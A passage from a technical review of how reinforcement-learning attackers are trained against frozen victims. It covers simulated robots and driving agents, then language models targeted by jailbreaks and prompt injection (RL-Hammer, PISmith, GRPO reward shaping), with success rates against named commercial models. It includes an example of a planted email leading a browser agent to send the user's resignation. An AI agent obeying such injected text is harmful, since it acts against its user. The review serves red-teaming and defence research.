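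A changed action isn't necessarily a worse one, either. A good runner should move differently when the blocker does, and a robot that takes an unusual step may be saving itself from a fall. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) combines this kind of short-term signal with the victim's long-term losses. Its attacker doesn't play the game. It only decides when to disturb the images that an Atari-playing victim receives, and a white-box gradient method computes the disturbance. Half of the attacker's reward is the share of attacks that changed the victim's action, minus the share of steps on which it attacked. The other half measures how far the victim's score has dropped from its upper bound toward its lower bound.

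Three attacks on Pong show how loosely the number of changed actions is related to the damage:

| Share of steps attacked | Share of attacks that changed the action | Victim's score |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 100% | −9.4 |
| 15% | 100% | −8.7 |
| 4% | 98% | −11.4 |

The attack that changed the fewest actions did the most harm. Li and colleagues also report that the short-term and long-term parts of the reward were negatively correlated in the simpler attacks they used for comparison. That correlation is harder to interpret because the short-term part penalizes frequent attacks, so an attacker that strikes more often may do more damage and still score worse on that part.

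### Estimating each step's share of the outcome

Peng and colleagues assumed that their attackers had even less information. These attackers are neutral agents, which take no part in the victims' task. They cannot see the victims' rewards, and they learn the result only at the end of an episode. One solution was to write a reward by hand, based on common ways of failing. At every step, this reward is a weighted sum of the damage to the victims and the delay to their task, with weights that the researchers choose for each task. However, the attackers need a complete view of the environment to compute it, which they would rarely have in practice.

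Their other solution estimates the reward from what the attackers can see. An LSTM, the type of network with a memory described earlier, reads the attackers' observations and outputs an estimated reward $\hat r_t$ for every step. When the episode ends, the training procedure compares the sum of these estimates with the actual outcome $R$, which is 0 if the victims completed their task and a large positive number if they did not:

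$$L = \left(R - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat r_t\right)^2.$$

Here $l$ is the length of the episode. If the sum always matched the outcome exactly, and the attackers did not discount later rewards, the estimated reward would rank their policies as the true reward does. Potential-based shaping also adds information during the episode without changing this ranking. But the loss depends only on the total. In a 200-step episode with an outcome of 1, the network can assign 0.005 to every step or 1 to the last step and 0 to the rest, and the loss is 0 in both cases. The network can therefore minimize the loss without finding the step that caused the failure.

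The method still worked well in several tests. Peng and colleagues compared it with a traditional reward of the kind used in the earlier attacks on competitive games, and report these average reductions in the victims' win rate:

| Task | Estimated reward | Traditional reward |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, eight marines on each side | 80% | 20% |
| StarCraft II, mixed teams of ten | 80% | 15% |
| StarCraft II, six victims against eight enemies | 90% | 90% |
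| Driving on a highway | 90% | 25% |
| Driving through an intersection | 45% | 30% |

With two attackers on the first map, training converged after 2 million episodes instead of 18 million. On the second map, the hand-written reward did about as well as the estimated one. On the third, the hardest for the victims, all the rewards produced similar results. Peng and colleagues found that victims with harder tasks were generally easier to attack. This is consistent with how sparse rewards work, because a victim that barely copes with its task fails more often, so even a simple reward provides plenty of information.

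Failures were not especially rare on the first map either. The victims lost about 5% of their games there without any attack, so 1,000 episodes would have included about 50 failures even with useless attackers. If the victims never failed by chance, every outcome with such attackers would be 0. The LSTM would then have no reward to distribute, and it could fit the outcomes perfectly by assigning 0 to every step.

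## How can the attacker find its first successes?

An attacker that has never made the victim fail has to try something different, but PPO usually explores by adding random noise to each action, which is a weak way to find new behavior. Suppose an attacker pushes a robot left or right at random for 100 steps. The pushes mostly cancel, typically leaving the equivalent of about 10 pushes in one direction, compared with 100 if the attacker always pushed the same way. The robot therefore stays close to its normal gait and rarely falls. Zheng and colleagues blame this kind of exploration for the slow learning of earlier attackers.

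### Rewarding the attacker for exploring

Zheng and colleagues add an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that the learner gives itself to drive exploration. Their method, IMAP (short for "intrinsically motivated adversarial policy"), uses PPO to maximise

$$J^{\text{IMAP}} = J^{\text{AP}} + \tau J_I,$$

where $J^{\text{AP}}$ is the negative of the victim's success rate, $J_I$ is the bonus and $\tau$ is its weight. The researchers designed four bonuses and advise using one at a time, because they may work against each other.

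The *state-coverage* bonus rewards an attacker for leading the victim into many different situations. If $d(s)$ is the share of time that the victim spends in state $s$ under the current attacker, the bonus is the entropy of that distribution:

$$J_I = -\sum_s d(s) \ln d(s).$$

A victim that spends equal time in each of four states gives an entropy of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If it spends 97% of its time in one state and 1% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.17.

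The *policy-coverage* bonus applies the same formula to $\rho(s)$, the sum of the distributions produced by every version of the attacker so far. The attacker earns little for returning to regions that earlier versions explored, so it keeps exploring new ones. Under the state-coverage bonus, it can keep earning the full bonus by covering the same region evenly in every round.

The *risk* bonus draws the victim towards a state $s^*$ that the attacker considers dangerous:

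$$J_I = -\sum_s d(s)\, \lVert s_\nu - s^* \rVert,$$

where $s_\nu$ is the victim's part of the state. By default, $s^*$ is the victim's own starting state. This makes sense for a runner, which cannot finish if it stays near the start. The risk bonus does not measure novelty at all, and has more in common with the shaping terms for tilt and torque.

Finally, the *divergence* bonus rewards new behaviour by the attacker, whether or not it takes the victim anywhere new. An extra network $\pi_m$ learns to imitate the attacker's past policies, and the bonus is

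$$J_I = \sum_s d(s)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\alpha, \pi_m).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how differently two policies distribute their probability over the possible actions. It is 0 when they are identical.

A robot's posture varies continuously and almost never repeats exactly, so the attacker cannot count its visits to each state. IMAP instead finds the $K$-th nearest state in its records, $s_K$, and estimates the density as

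$$d(s) \approx \frac{1}{\lVert s - s_K \rVert}.$$

Differentiating the entropy then gives a bonus of $\ln \lVert s - s_K \rVert - 1$ for each visit to $s$, where $s_K$ is the $K$-th nearest neighbour of $s$. The bonus is 3.9 higher when that neighbour is 0.5 away than when it is 0.01 away. State coverage uses neighbours from only the latest batch of records, while policy coverage uses neighbours from all records since training began.

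### Reducing the bonus when it distracts

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but these bonuses do not. An attacker might make a robot wander all over a maze and collect a large bonus, even though the robot still reaches its goal. Zheng and colleagues therefore adjust the weight $\tau$ after every round of training:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - \eta\left(J^{\text{AP}}_{k+1} - J^{\text{AP}}_k\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

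Here $\lambda$ starts at 0 and cannot become negative, and $\eta$ sets the speed of the adjustment. Because the changes accumulate, $\lambda$ always equals $\eta$ times the gap between the attack's best success rate so far and its current one. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and the attacker once made the victim fail in 60% of episodes but now manages only 40%. Then $\lambda = 5 \times 0.2 = 1$, and the bonus counts for half its normal weight. The bonus returns to full weight when the success rate is back at 60%. An attacker that has never succeeded has no gap, so its exploration bonus stays at full weight.

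### Results with sparse rewards

Zheng and colleagues tested IMAP on nine simulated robot tasks. In six the robot had to run or stand up, in two it had to find its way through a maze, and in one an arm had to reach a point. The attacker falsified the victim's observations. For comparison, the researchers trained SA-RL attackers with the same yes-or-no reward but no bonus. The table gives the victim's average score over 1,000 episodes for five of the tasks, and the average for all nine. A victim that always succeeds scores close to 1, and one that always fails scores about 0 or slightly less.

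| Task | No attack | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence | Best bonus with adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseWalker (two legs) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
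| Arm reaching a point | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.51 | −0.10 |
| Average of all nine | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The right bonus can make a large difference. On SparseWalker, SA-RL barely harmed the walker after 5 million training steps, while the risk bonus led to an attack that nearly always worked after 500,000.

On average, however, the risk bonus did worse than no bonus, and it had almost no effect on the half-cheetah, the standing humanoid or the ant in the maze. One possible reason is that this bonus is a penalty at every step, so the attacker can also reduce the total penalty by ending the episode early. The walker's episode ends when it falls. In the standard half-cheetah and standing-up tasks, a fall does not end the episode, so the attacker could not reduce the penalty this way.

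The average of 0.21 in the last column overstates IMAP's advantage over SA-RL, because it uses the best of four bonuses for each task, while SA-RL had only one attempt. A fairer comparison is to use policy coverage in every task, which gives IMAP an average of 0.28 against SA-RL's 0.40. The adaptive weight also looks less useful than it first appears, since picking the best bonus for each task without it gives an average of 0.11, a stronger attack than the 0.21 with it. The adaptive weight improved on the best plain bonus in only four of the nine tasks, and in SparseWalker it undid most of the bonus's benefit.

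Trying all four bonuses with and without the adaptive weight takes eight times as much training as trying just one combination. A developer may still find this worthwhile, since a single successful attack is enough to reveal a fault. Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with policy coverage, which had the best average of the four.

Policy coverage with the adaptive weight also raised the attacker's win rate in two competitive games, from 59.64% to 83.91% in You Shall Not Pass and from 47.02% to 56.96% in Kick and Defend. The gain in You Shall Not Pass partly reflects a weak baseline, since Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% in that game without any bonus. But the new attacker also played differently, moving to intercept the runner instead of collapsing on the ground as the baseline attacker did.

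In these games, the bonus is a weighted average of the novelty of the attacker's states and the novelty of the victim's. When the weight on the victim's states was 0, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell back to 60%. This result and the published formula imply that the gain came from pushing the victim into new states, although the paper's text attributes it to the novelty of the attacker's states.

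### Novelty that matters to the victim

A distance between raw states treats every number in them alike. In You Shall Not Pass, several hundred numbers describe the two humanoids, and an attacker can reach a new state just by waving an arm in a way that doesn't affect the runner.

Gong, Yang and colleagues, in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (2022), measure a state's novelty in terms of the victim's expected future reward. They first train a network to estimate that reward in each state. The layer just before the output, $\phi(s)$, summarises the information used in the estimate, so states that differ only in details irrelevant to the estimate should have similar $\phi(s)$.

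Two further networks then measure how new a summary is. The first, $g$, has random parameters that never change. The second, $\hat g$, learns to reproduce the output of $g$ for the states the attacker visits, and its error is the bonus:

$$e = \lVert \hat g(\phi(s)) - g(\phi(s)) \rVert^2.$$

The error is small for familiar states, because $\hat g$ has trained on them, and usually larger for new ones. This technique, *random network distillation*, comes from general research on exploration. Gong and colleagues compared attackers with no bonus, with a bonus based on raw observations, and with the victim-aware bonus. The figures are the attackers' win rates:

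| Game | No bonus | Raw observations | Victim-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Kick and Defend | 76% | 79% | 84% |
| Humanoid sumo | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| Ant sumo | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ant race | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| StarCraft II | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Each evaluation used 100 games, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The clearest gain was in the ant race, where two four-legged robots start face to face and each tries to reach its finish line first. Attacks on ant robots had barely worked before. In ant sumo, the attackers learned to leave the arena and accept a draw, with or without the bonus.

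The bonus may also have led to a different kind of attack. In You Shall Not Pass, Gong and colleagues hid the blocker's movements from the runner. The runner then avoided defeat in 99% of games against the best attacker trained without a bonus, but in only 40% against the best victim-aware attacker. The victim-aware attacker therefore did not depend entirely on what the runner observed.

### Reading the victim's network

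Gong and colleagues had to estimate the victim's expected return from outside. An attacker with white-box access can read the victim's own estimate directly. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) gave a PPO attacker extra inputs from the victim's networks at every step: the victim's action probabilities, its estimate of its future return and the activations of the last layer before its outputs. The probabilities help the attacker predict what the victim will do next. The return estimate is useful because the game is roughly zero-sum, so the attacker's expected return is about the negative of the victim's.

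In tests against 20 frozen victims in a simulated football game where each side controls eleven players, attackers with access to the victim's activations did as well after 5 million training steps as black-box attackers did after 50 million. Attackers with access to only the victim's action probabilities and return estimate gained less, but still outperformed the black-box attackers. In a separate test on the language model GPT-2, white-box access sped up learning only modestly.

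The football reward was dense, however. An attacker earned 1 point for a goal and 0.1 for every tenth of the field that it advanced the ball, so it had feedback long before it first scored. The tenfold speed-up therefore shows that internal access helps an attacker learn from frequent feedback, but not that it helps find a rare first failure. An attacker rewarded only when the victim fails still earns nothing for lowering the victim's estimate of its own return, even if it can see that estimate.

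### Starting close to a failure

The robot in the earlier example falls only after twenty correct choices between left and right, which random pushing achieves about once in a million tries. If the attacker has a recording of one fall and can start its episodes anywhere along it, it can begin just before the last push, where a random choice works half the time. Once it has learned that push, it starts one push earlier, where a random choice again works half the time. If one success is enough to learn each push, learning the whole sequence takes about 40 tries.

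This is the *backward algorithm*, which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen introduced in 2018 for a video game with very rare rewards. It splits one hard problem into many easy ones, but someone has to supply the first example of the agent failing.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) looked for that first failure in simulated traffic. A car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian crosses. The attacker controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The car follows a fixed driving formula instead of a trained policy, but the attacker faces the same kind of single-agent problem.

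*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. It replaces a hard perturbation budget with a penalty at every step that grows with how unusual the attacker's disturbance is. It also gives the attacker a very large penalty if the episode ends without a collision. Until the attacker causes its first collision, every episode ends with the same large penalty, so only the per-step penalty varies. The attacker therefore learns to avoid unusual disturbances, which leads it away from failures because a good car crashes only in unusual circumstances.

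*Go-Explore*, an algorithm from research on video games, separates getting somewhere from exploring further. It keeps a pool of points that it has reached, each with the list of actions that led there. In every round it does the following:

1. It picks a point from the pool, favouring those that it has rarely visited and those with a high estimated value.
2. It restarts the simulation and replays the recorded actions to return to that point.
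3. It acts at random from there and adds any new points to the pool.

PPO, by contrast, starts every episode from the beginning and has to get through the early steps again with noisy actions.

Koren and Kochenderfer gave PPO, Monte Carlo tree search and Go-Explore 100 rounds each. In an easy version of the scenario, where the reward included a shaping term for the final distance between car and pedestrian, all three found collisions, and PPO found the most likely one. When Koren and Kochenderfer removed the shaping term and moved the pedestrian further back, PPO no longer found any collisions. Tree search still found some when the episode had 50 steps, but none when it was divided into 100 steps of half the length. Go-Explore found collisions in both cases.

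Go-Explore reached its collisions through random actions, so they were not especially likely. Koren and Kochenderfer therefore used each method's best collision as the recording for a round of backward training. This produced more likely collisions in every case, because the attacker could depart from the recording wherever a more ordinary disturbance worked as well.

The first failure can also come from a simulator that takes less compute. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, found collisions in a simplified version of the crosswalk scenario and used them as recordings for backward training in an accurate version. The attacker started ten steps before the end of a recording and moved back four steps whenever it caused a collision. Because some collisions occur only in the simpler simulator, the researchers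 discarded a recording if the attacker moved back five times in a row without causing a collision, and could then try another.

They made the cheap simulator inaccurate in different ways. The table shows how many simulation steps the search took when the attacker also kept the network it had trained in the cheap simulator:

| Simplification | Steps in the cheap simulator | Further steps in the accurate one | Steps in the accurate one when starting from scratch |
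|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times as long | 25,600 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Quantities rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filter to smooth the pedestrian measurements | 112,000 | 2,750 | 44,800 |

In the last row, the search needed only 6.1% as many steps in the accurate simulator, but it also needed 112,000 steps in the less accurate one. It saves computation overall only if a step in the less accurate simulator takes less than about 38% as much computation as a step in the accurate one. That is plausible for an industrial driving simulator with detailed sensor models, which is the use Koren and colleagues have in mind.

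### Learning from weaker versions of the victim

Victims fail often early in training. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used those early failures to predict where the finished victim would fail. One of the victims was a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stay standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who picked starting postures at random would need more episodes than the whole of training to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

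The researchers trained a network to predict the probability $f(x, \theta)$ that a victim fails when it starts in condition $x$. The second input, $\theta$, describes the version of the victim, for example by how long it had trained. The training data came from episodes that the victim had already played while learning. An idealised case explains why this can work:

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\, h(\theta).$$

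Here $g$ is the difficulty of the starting condition and $h$ is the weakness of the version. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the same number of episodes contains 100 times as many failures for learning $g$. The search can ignore $h$ for the final version, which is hard to estimate, because $g$ alone determines which starting conditions are the most dangerous.

To find a failure, the program draws a batch of random starting conditions, runs the victim on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new batches until the victim fails. Uesato and colleagues tested five victims for each of two tasks, and report these medians:

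| Task | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid staying upright | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving around a track | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |

For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the total speed-up was 61-fold. A simpler method, which reran every starting condition that had caused a failure during training, needed about 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. For one of the five victims it found no failures, because that victim had learned to handle all those conditions but could still fail in others.

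The predictor can also help estimate how often the victim fails, which an attacker's success rate does not measure. The program runs dangerous starting conditions more often than they would normally occur and gives each failure proportionally less weight. If it runs a condition ten times as often as usual, a failure there counts as a tenth. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

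This method controls only where an episode starts, so it cannot find a failure that requires a sequence of well-timed pushes. It also depends on early versions failing in ways related to the final version's failures. If the humanoid acquired a weakness late in training, the early records may not show it. The attack on KataGo also used earlier versions of its victim, but only as practice opponents.

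### What each method requires

IMAP needs the least access. The attacker has to observe the state, run the victim many times and learn whether it succeeded. The victim-aware bonus also requires the victim's reward at every step. Zheng and colleagues write that the bonus requires the victim's value function, but Gong and colleagues estimate that function from the rewards and never read the victim's network. Casper and colleagues' attackers read the network at every step of the game. An outsider can do this only if the developer has published the network or someone has leaked it.

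Restart methods need a simulator that can return to a chosen moment. Koren and Kochenderfer's version of Go-Explore gets there by replaying actions, which works only if the same actions always lead to the same result. If the victim or the simulator makes random choices, the tester has to fix the random numbers or save and reload the complete state, including any memory in the victim's network. Neither is possible on a physical robot, so these methods work only in simulation.

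The predictor of Uesato and colleagues needs records of the starting condition and outcome of each episode in the victim's training. If those records are missing, someone can run saved copies of earlier versions of the victim to collect failures instead. Usually only the developer has the records or the saved copies, and the developer has to decide to keep them before training ends.

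## How are attackers trained against a frozen language model?

The single-agent reduction also applies when the victim is a language model, because the model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it. The attacker is usually a second language model. Its action is a piece of text, and the environment's response is whatever the victim writes or does after reading it. A judge, which may be a short program or a third language model, then decides whether the attack worked.

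In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user and tries to obtain something that the victim's developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker is someone other than the user, who plants instructions in material the victim reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, to make the victim do a different task. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the victim is an *agent*, a language model that can use tools to send messages, change files or move money.

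### One decision or several

Let $x$ describe the attacker's goal and the user's task, and let $y$ be the text that the attacker writes. The frozen victim gives response $z$ with probability $\pi_\nu(z \mid x, y)$, and the judge returns a reward $r(x, z)$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The attacker's expected reward is

$$R'_\alpha(x, y) = \sum_z \pi_\nu(z \mid x, y)\, r(x, z).$$

This averages over the victim's behaviour as before, but there is no next state because the episode ends after the attacker's single action. Such a one-step problem is called a *contextual bandit*. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) formulates the same problem as an MDP in which each token is an action and the state includes the text so far. Adding a token has a deterministic effect, and the victim responds only after the last token, so only the final reward is still uncertain.

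The attacker's problem can be a single step even when the victim uses tools. If the attacker plants one email and the victim then takes thirty steps, all thirty are part of the response to one action. But a longer response gives the attack more chances to fail. InjecAgent, a common benchmark, tests a single decision by the victim. In *Heads of Security* (2026), for example, an attack on InjecAgent tasks succeeds if the victim's first tool call names the attacker's tool. AgentDojo, a harder benchmark, runs the whole task and checks whether, say, the right amount of money reached the attacker's account. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained attackers for both in *PISmith*. Against GPT-4o-mini, a single attempt succeeded 99% of the time on InjecAgent and 62% on AgentDojo. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 95% and 24%. Training the attacker on a wider range of tasks raised the 24% to 52%,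 so the victim's resistance explains only part of the gap.

The problem becomes sequential when the attacker can act again after seeing a response. In a conversation, the victim's next reply depends on everything said so far, so the state must include the whole dialogue. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains attackers for conversations as well as for single messages. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave its attacker five attempts per session. The attacker received the victim's output and a score after each attempt, and the best of the five scores counted. The attacker's best next text depends on what it has already tried, even if the victim keeps no memory between attempts.

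OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more elaborate version used on the company's browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the victim and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retry several times before committing to a final version. In the published example, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI reports that its attacker could lead the victim through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, but gives no success rates. An outsider could not copy the method exactly, because OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning.

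### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Most of these attackers learn by *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It keeps PPO's clipped objective but drops the second network that predicts returns. Instead, the attacker writes a group of $K$ texts for the same task, and the group's average reward $\bar r$ serves as the yardstick:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

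where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one of eight texts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing, as with PPO when every episode ends the same way. The same happens if all eight succeed.

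The training schedule in *Heads of Security* makes 40 passes through 310 tasks, with eight texts per task on each pass. This gives 12,400 groups of eight, or 99,200 attempts. If the success rate stayed at 1 in 1,000, only about 99 of those groups would contain a success. Partial progress does not help, because a call to the right tool with the wrong recipient counts as a failure.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, found that plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with no special defence, but stayed near zero against commercial or defended models. Yin and colleagues used a different attacker model and had more success with plain GRPO, reaching 46% against GPT-4o-mini on InjecAgent but only 6% against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which was trained specifically to ignore injected instructions.

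Rare successes can also harm training. Yin and colleagues observed that the attacker copies the wording of the few texts that happened to work, and the entropy of its token choices falls. Each group of texts it samples then contains near-identical texts, which usually fail together, and learning stops before the attacker finds anything that works widely.

### Training on an easy and a hard victim together

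Wen and colleagues call their method RL-Hammer. It tests every text on two frozen victims, the one they want to attack and an easier one, and gives partial credit:

| Which victims the text fools | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the hard one | $\alpha$ |
| Only the easy one | $1 - \alpha$ |
| Neither | 0 |

Here $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If three of eight texts fool the easy victim and none fools the hard one, the rewards still differ within the group, so the attacker can learn from them. This helps with the hard victim only if some of what works on the easy one also works on the hard one. Wen and colleagues occasionally saw this midway through training on an easy victim. But an attacker that finished training on the easy victim had specialised too far, and it still earned almost no reward when trained further on GPT-4o. The attack on KataGo, by contrast, moved successfully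 from weaker victims to stronger ones.

The following success rates come from 100 InjecAgent tasks that the attackers had not trained on:

| Victim | Untrained attacker | Trained on the easy victim only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 43% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 13% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 72% |

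For GPT-5, the researchers also included the smaller GPT-5-mini in training. They write that RL-Hammer reached at least 80% on every victim, but the rates in the last two rows are lower. All these victims date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates do not describe current models.

As with robots, an attacker trained against one victim may be nearly useless against another. The attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B but only 1% of the time against GPT-5. Comparing two victims fairly therefore requires training a separate attacker against each, as *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) does to test its defence.

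Chen and colleagues object that a real attacker can rarely add a weaker model to the system under attack. A developer can add one, but then has to run every text on both victim models.

### Keeping the attacker exploring

Yin and colleagues train the attacker only against the hard victim and change the learning rule by adding an entropy bonus when the attacker's choices become too predictable. The bonus is largest when the attacker rarely succeeds. It switches off above a fixed level of entropy because the attacker would otherwise start producing incoherent text.

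They also give successful texts more weight when they are rare. In the group with one success, the seven failures together weigh as much as the success, yet a failure says little about what would have worked. The method multiplies the advantage of each successful text by

$$w(\bar r) = 1 + (w_{\max} - 1)\,\frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau} \quad \text{for } \bar r < \tau,$$

and leaves it unchanged once the average reward reaches the threshold $\tau$. With $w_{\max} = 5$ and $\tau = 0.25$, one success in eight counts three times as much as usual. This does nothing for a group without a success, so the method needs the entropy bonus to produce some first.

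The researchers trained on 100 examples of a question-answering task and tested the attackers on 13 benchmarks, with Meta-SecAlign-8B as the victim:

| Training method | Average success rate of a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight on successes only | 9% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both changes | 87% |

The advantage over RL-Hammer depends on the test. Against the same victim on InjecAgent, the two methods reached 99% and 98%. The amount of training also matters. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares both methods at an equal budget and then at their published training schedules. With the published schedules, both improved against nearly every defence, but the benchmark's own attack was still stronger than either against eight defences.

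### Scoring failed attempts

A graded judge can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Chen and colleagues keep the best text found so far, $y^*$, and ask a language model whether each new text is more likely to succeed. The probability that the model gives to "yes" becomes part of the reward:

$$R = a\, r^{\text{sec}} + b\, r^{\text{util}} + c\, P(y \succ y^*).$$

The first term records whether the attack succeeded, and the optional second term records whether the victim also finished the user's task. The third term, a model's judgment comparing two texts, usually differs between texts even when all of them fail. But that model is given only the tasks and the two texts, not the victim's response, so its judgment can't reflect how close this particular victim came to complying with the attack.

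On AgentDojo, the attacks succeeded in 58% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best handwritten templates. They also succeeded in 21.9% of cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B. These rates are not comparable with those for RL-Hammer, which measure how well a trained attacker handles new tasks. This attacker trains from scratch on each pair of tasks, with up to 260 tries, so its rates measure how often a search succeeds.

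For several defences, Nasr and colleagues based the attacker's graded score partly on the probability that the victim assigned to the target output, which requires access to the victim's token probabilities. They tested 12 defences but used reinforcement learning on only four. The attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, both jailbreak defences, and in every case tested against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. Against the fourth, Data Sentinel, it made the victim perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy. Its score against Data Sentinel stayed low at first, then jumped once a few texts had partly worked.

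GRPO is especially sensitive to extra rewards because it rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose every attack in a group fails, but some texts receive 0.01 for correct formatting. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this small difference into advantages almost as large as those for a successful attack. This may explain why Wen and colleagues found that even a small separate reward for format made the attacker learn the format and neglect the attack. They solved this by rewarding only texts that both succeeded and had the right format.

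### Starting from a trained model

Every attacker in these studies begins as a language model that can already write fluent text, which gives it an advantage over the robot attackers. Some methods add a *warm start*, a round of training on example attacks before reinforcement learning begins. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), an early attacker by Ethan Perez and colleagues used a warm start but covered only a limited range of test cases.

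A warm start is not always necessary. Wen and colleagues compared RL-Hammer, which uses no example attacks, with Jailbreak-R1, which starts from a large curated set. On a jailbreak benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-4o succeeded 99% of the time with RL-Hammer and 10% with Jailbreak-R1. The two methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to measure the value of the examples.

### Collapse onto one attack

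A trained attacker often uses the same approach for every task because the objective doesn't reward variety. A one-step problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and a single phrasing that works on every task earns the full reward. This is a drawback for developers, who want to find as many different weaknesses as possible.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* by rewarding the attacker for novelty, like the exploration bonuses for robot attackers. They report that their method found a wider range of test cases than earlier methods and was no less effective.

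Later results show that an attacker can easily earn such a bonus without finding anything new. Wen and colleagues tried rewards for differences in wording and in meaning. The attackers still succeeded at least 97% of the time, and their texts scored as much more varied. But when the researchers read the texts, they found the same underlying attack with changed capital letters, different words or an irrelevant question in front. A language model's similarity ratings were also misleading. The unmodified attacker's texts were rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity, while those of an attacker rewarded for differences in meaning were rated only 0.01, even though that attacker had never trained against the rating model. Separate training runs sometimes settled on different approaches, so repeating training with new random seeds is a simple way to find more.

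In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the collapse more directly. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the victim, and a statistical method reduces these descriptions to a small dictionary of basic strategies. A second language model then rates, from 0 to 1, how fully the dictionary explains a new attack. If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its dictionary should explain attacks from other sources increasingly well. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 with one victim and 0.35 with another. The PISmith attacker's score stagnated or fell after the early rounds.

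They therefore reward the attacker for strategies missing from its dictionary $D$:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = r_{\text{atk}}\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ES}(D, y)\bigr),$$

where $r_{\text{atk}}$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{ES}$ is the explanation score. A success that the dictionary explains at 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1, while one that it explains at 0.2 earns 0.8. The dictionary keeps its old entries, so returning to an earlier strategy pays little. With this reward, the scores on outside attacks rose to about 0.60 and 0.77. Because a failed text earns no bonus, the reward cannot help an attacker find its first success.

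He and colleagues also found that more successful attacks do not necessarily make better training material. Against one victim, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. Yet after the victim was trained with reinforcement learning on the PISmith attacks, the strongest of three new attacks still succeeded on 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 after training on the RL-Hammer attacks. The evidence is weak, because the results in the other three comparisons differed by only one or two tasks, and one of those comparisons favoured PISmith.

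### When the attacker learns to fool the judge

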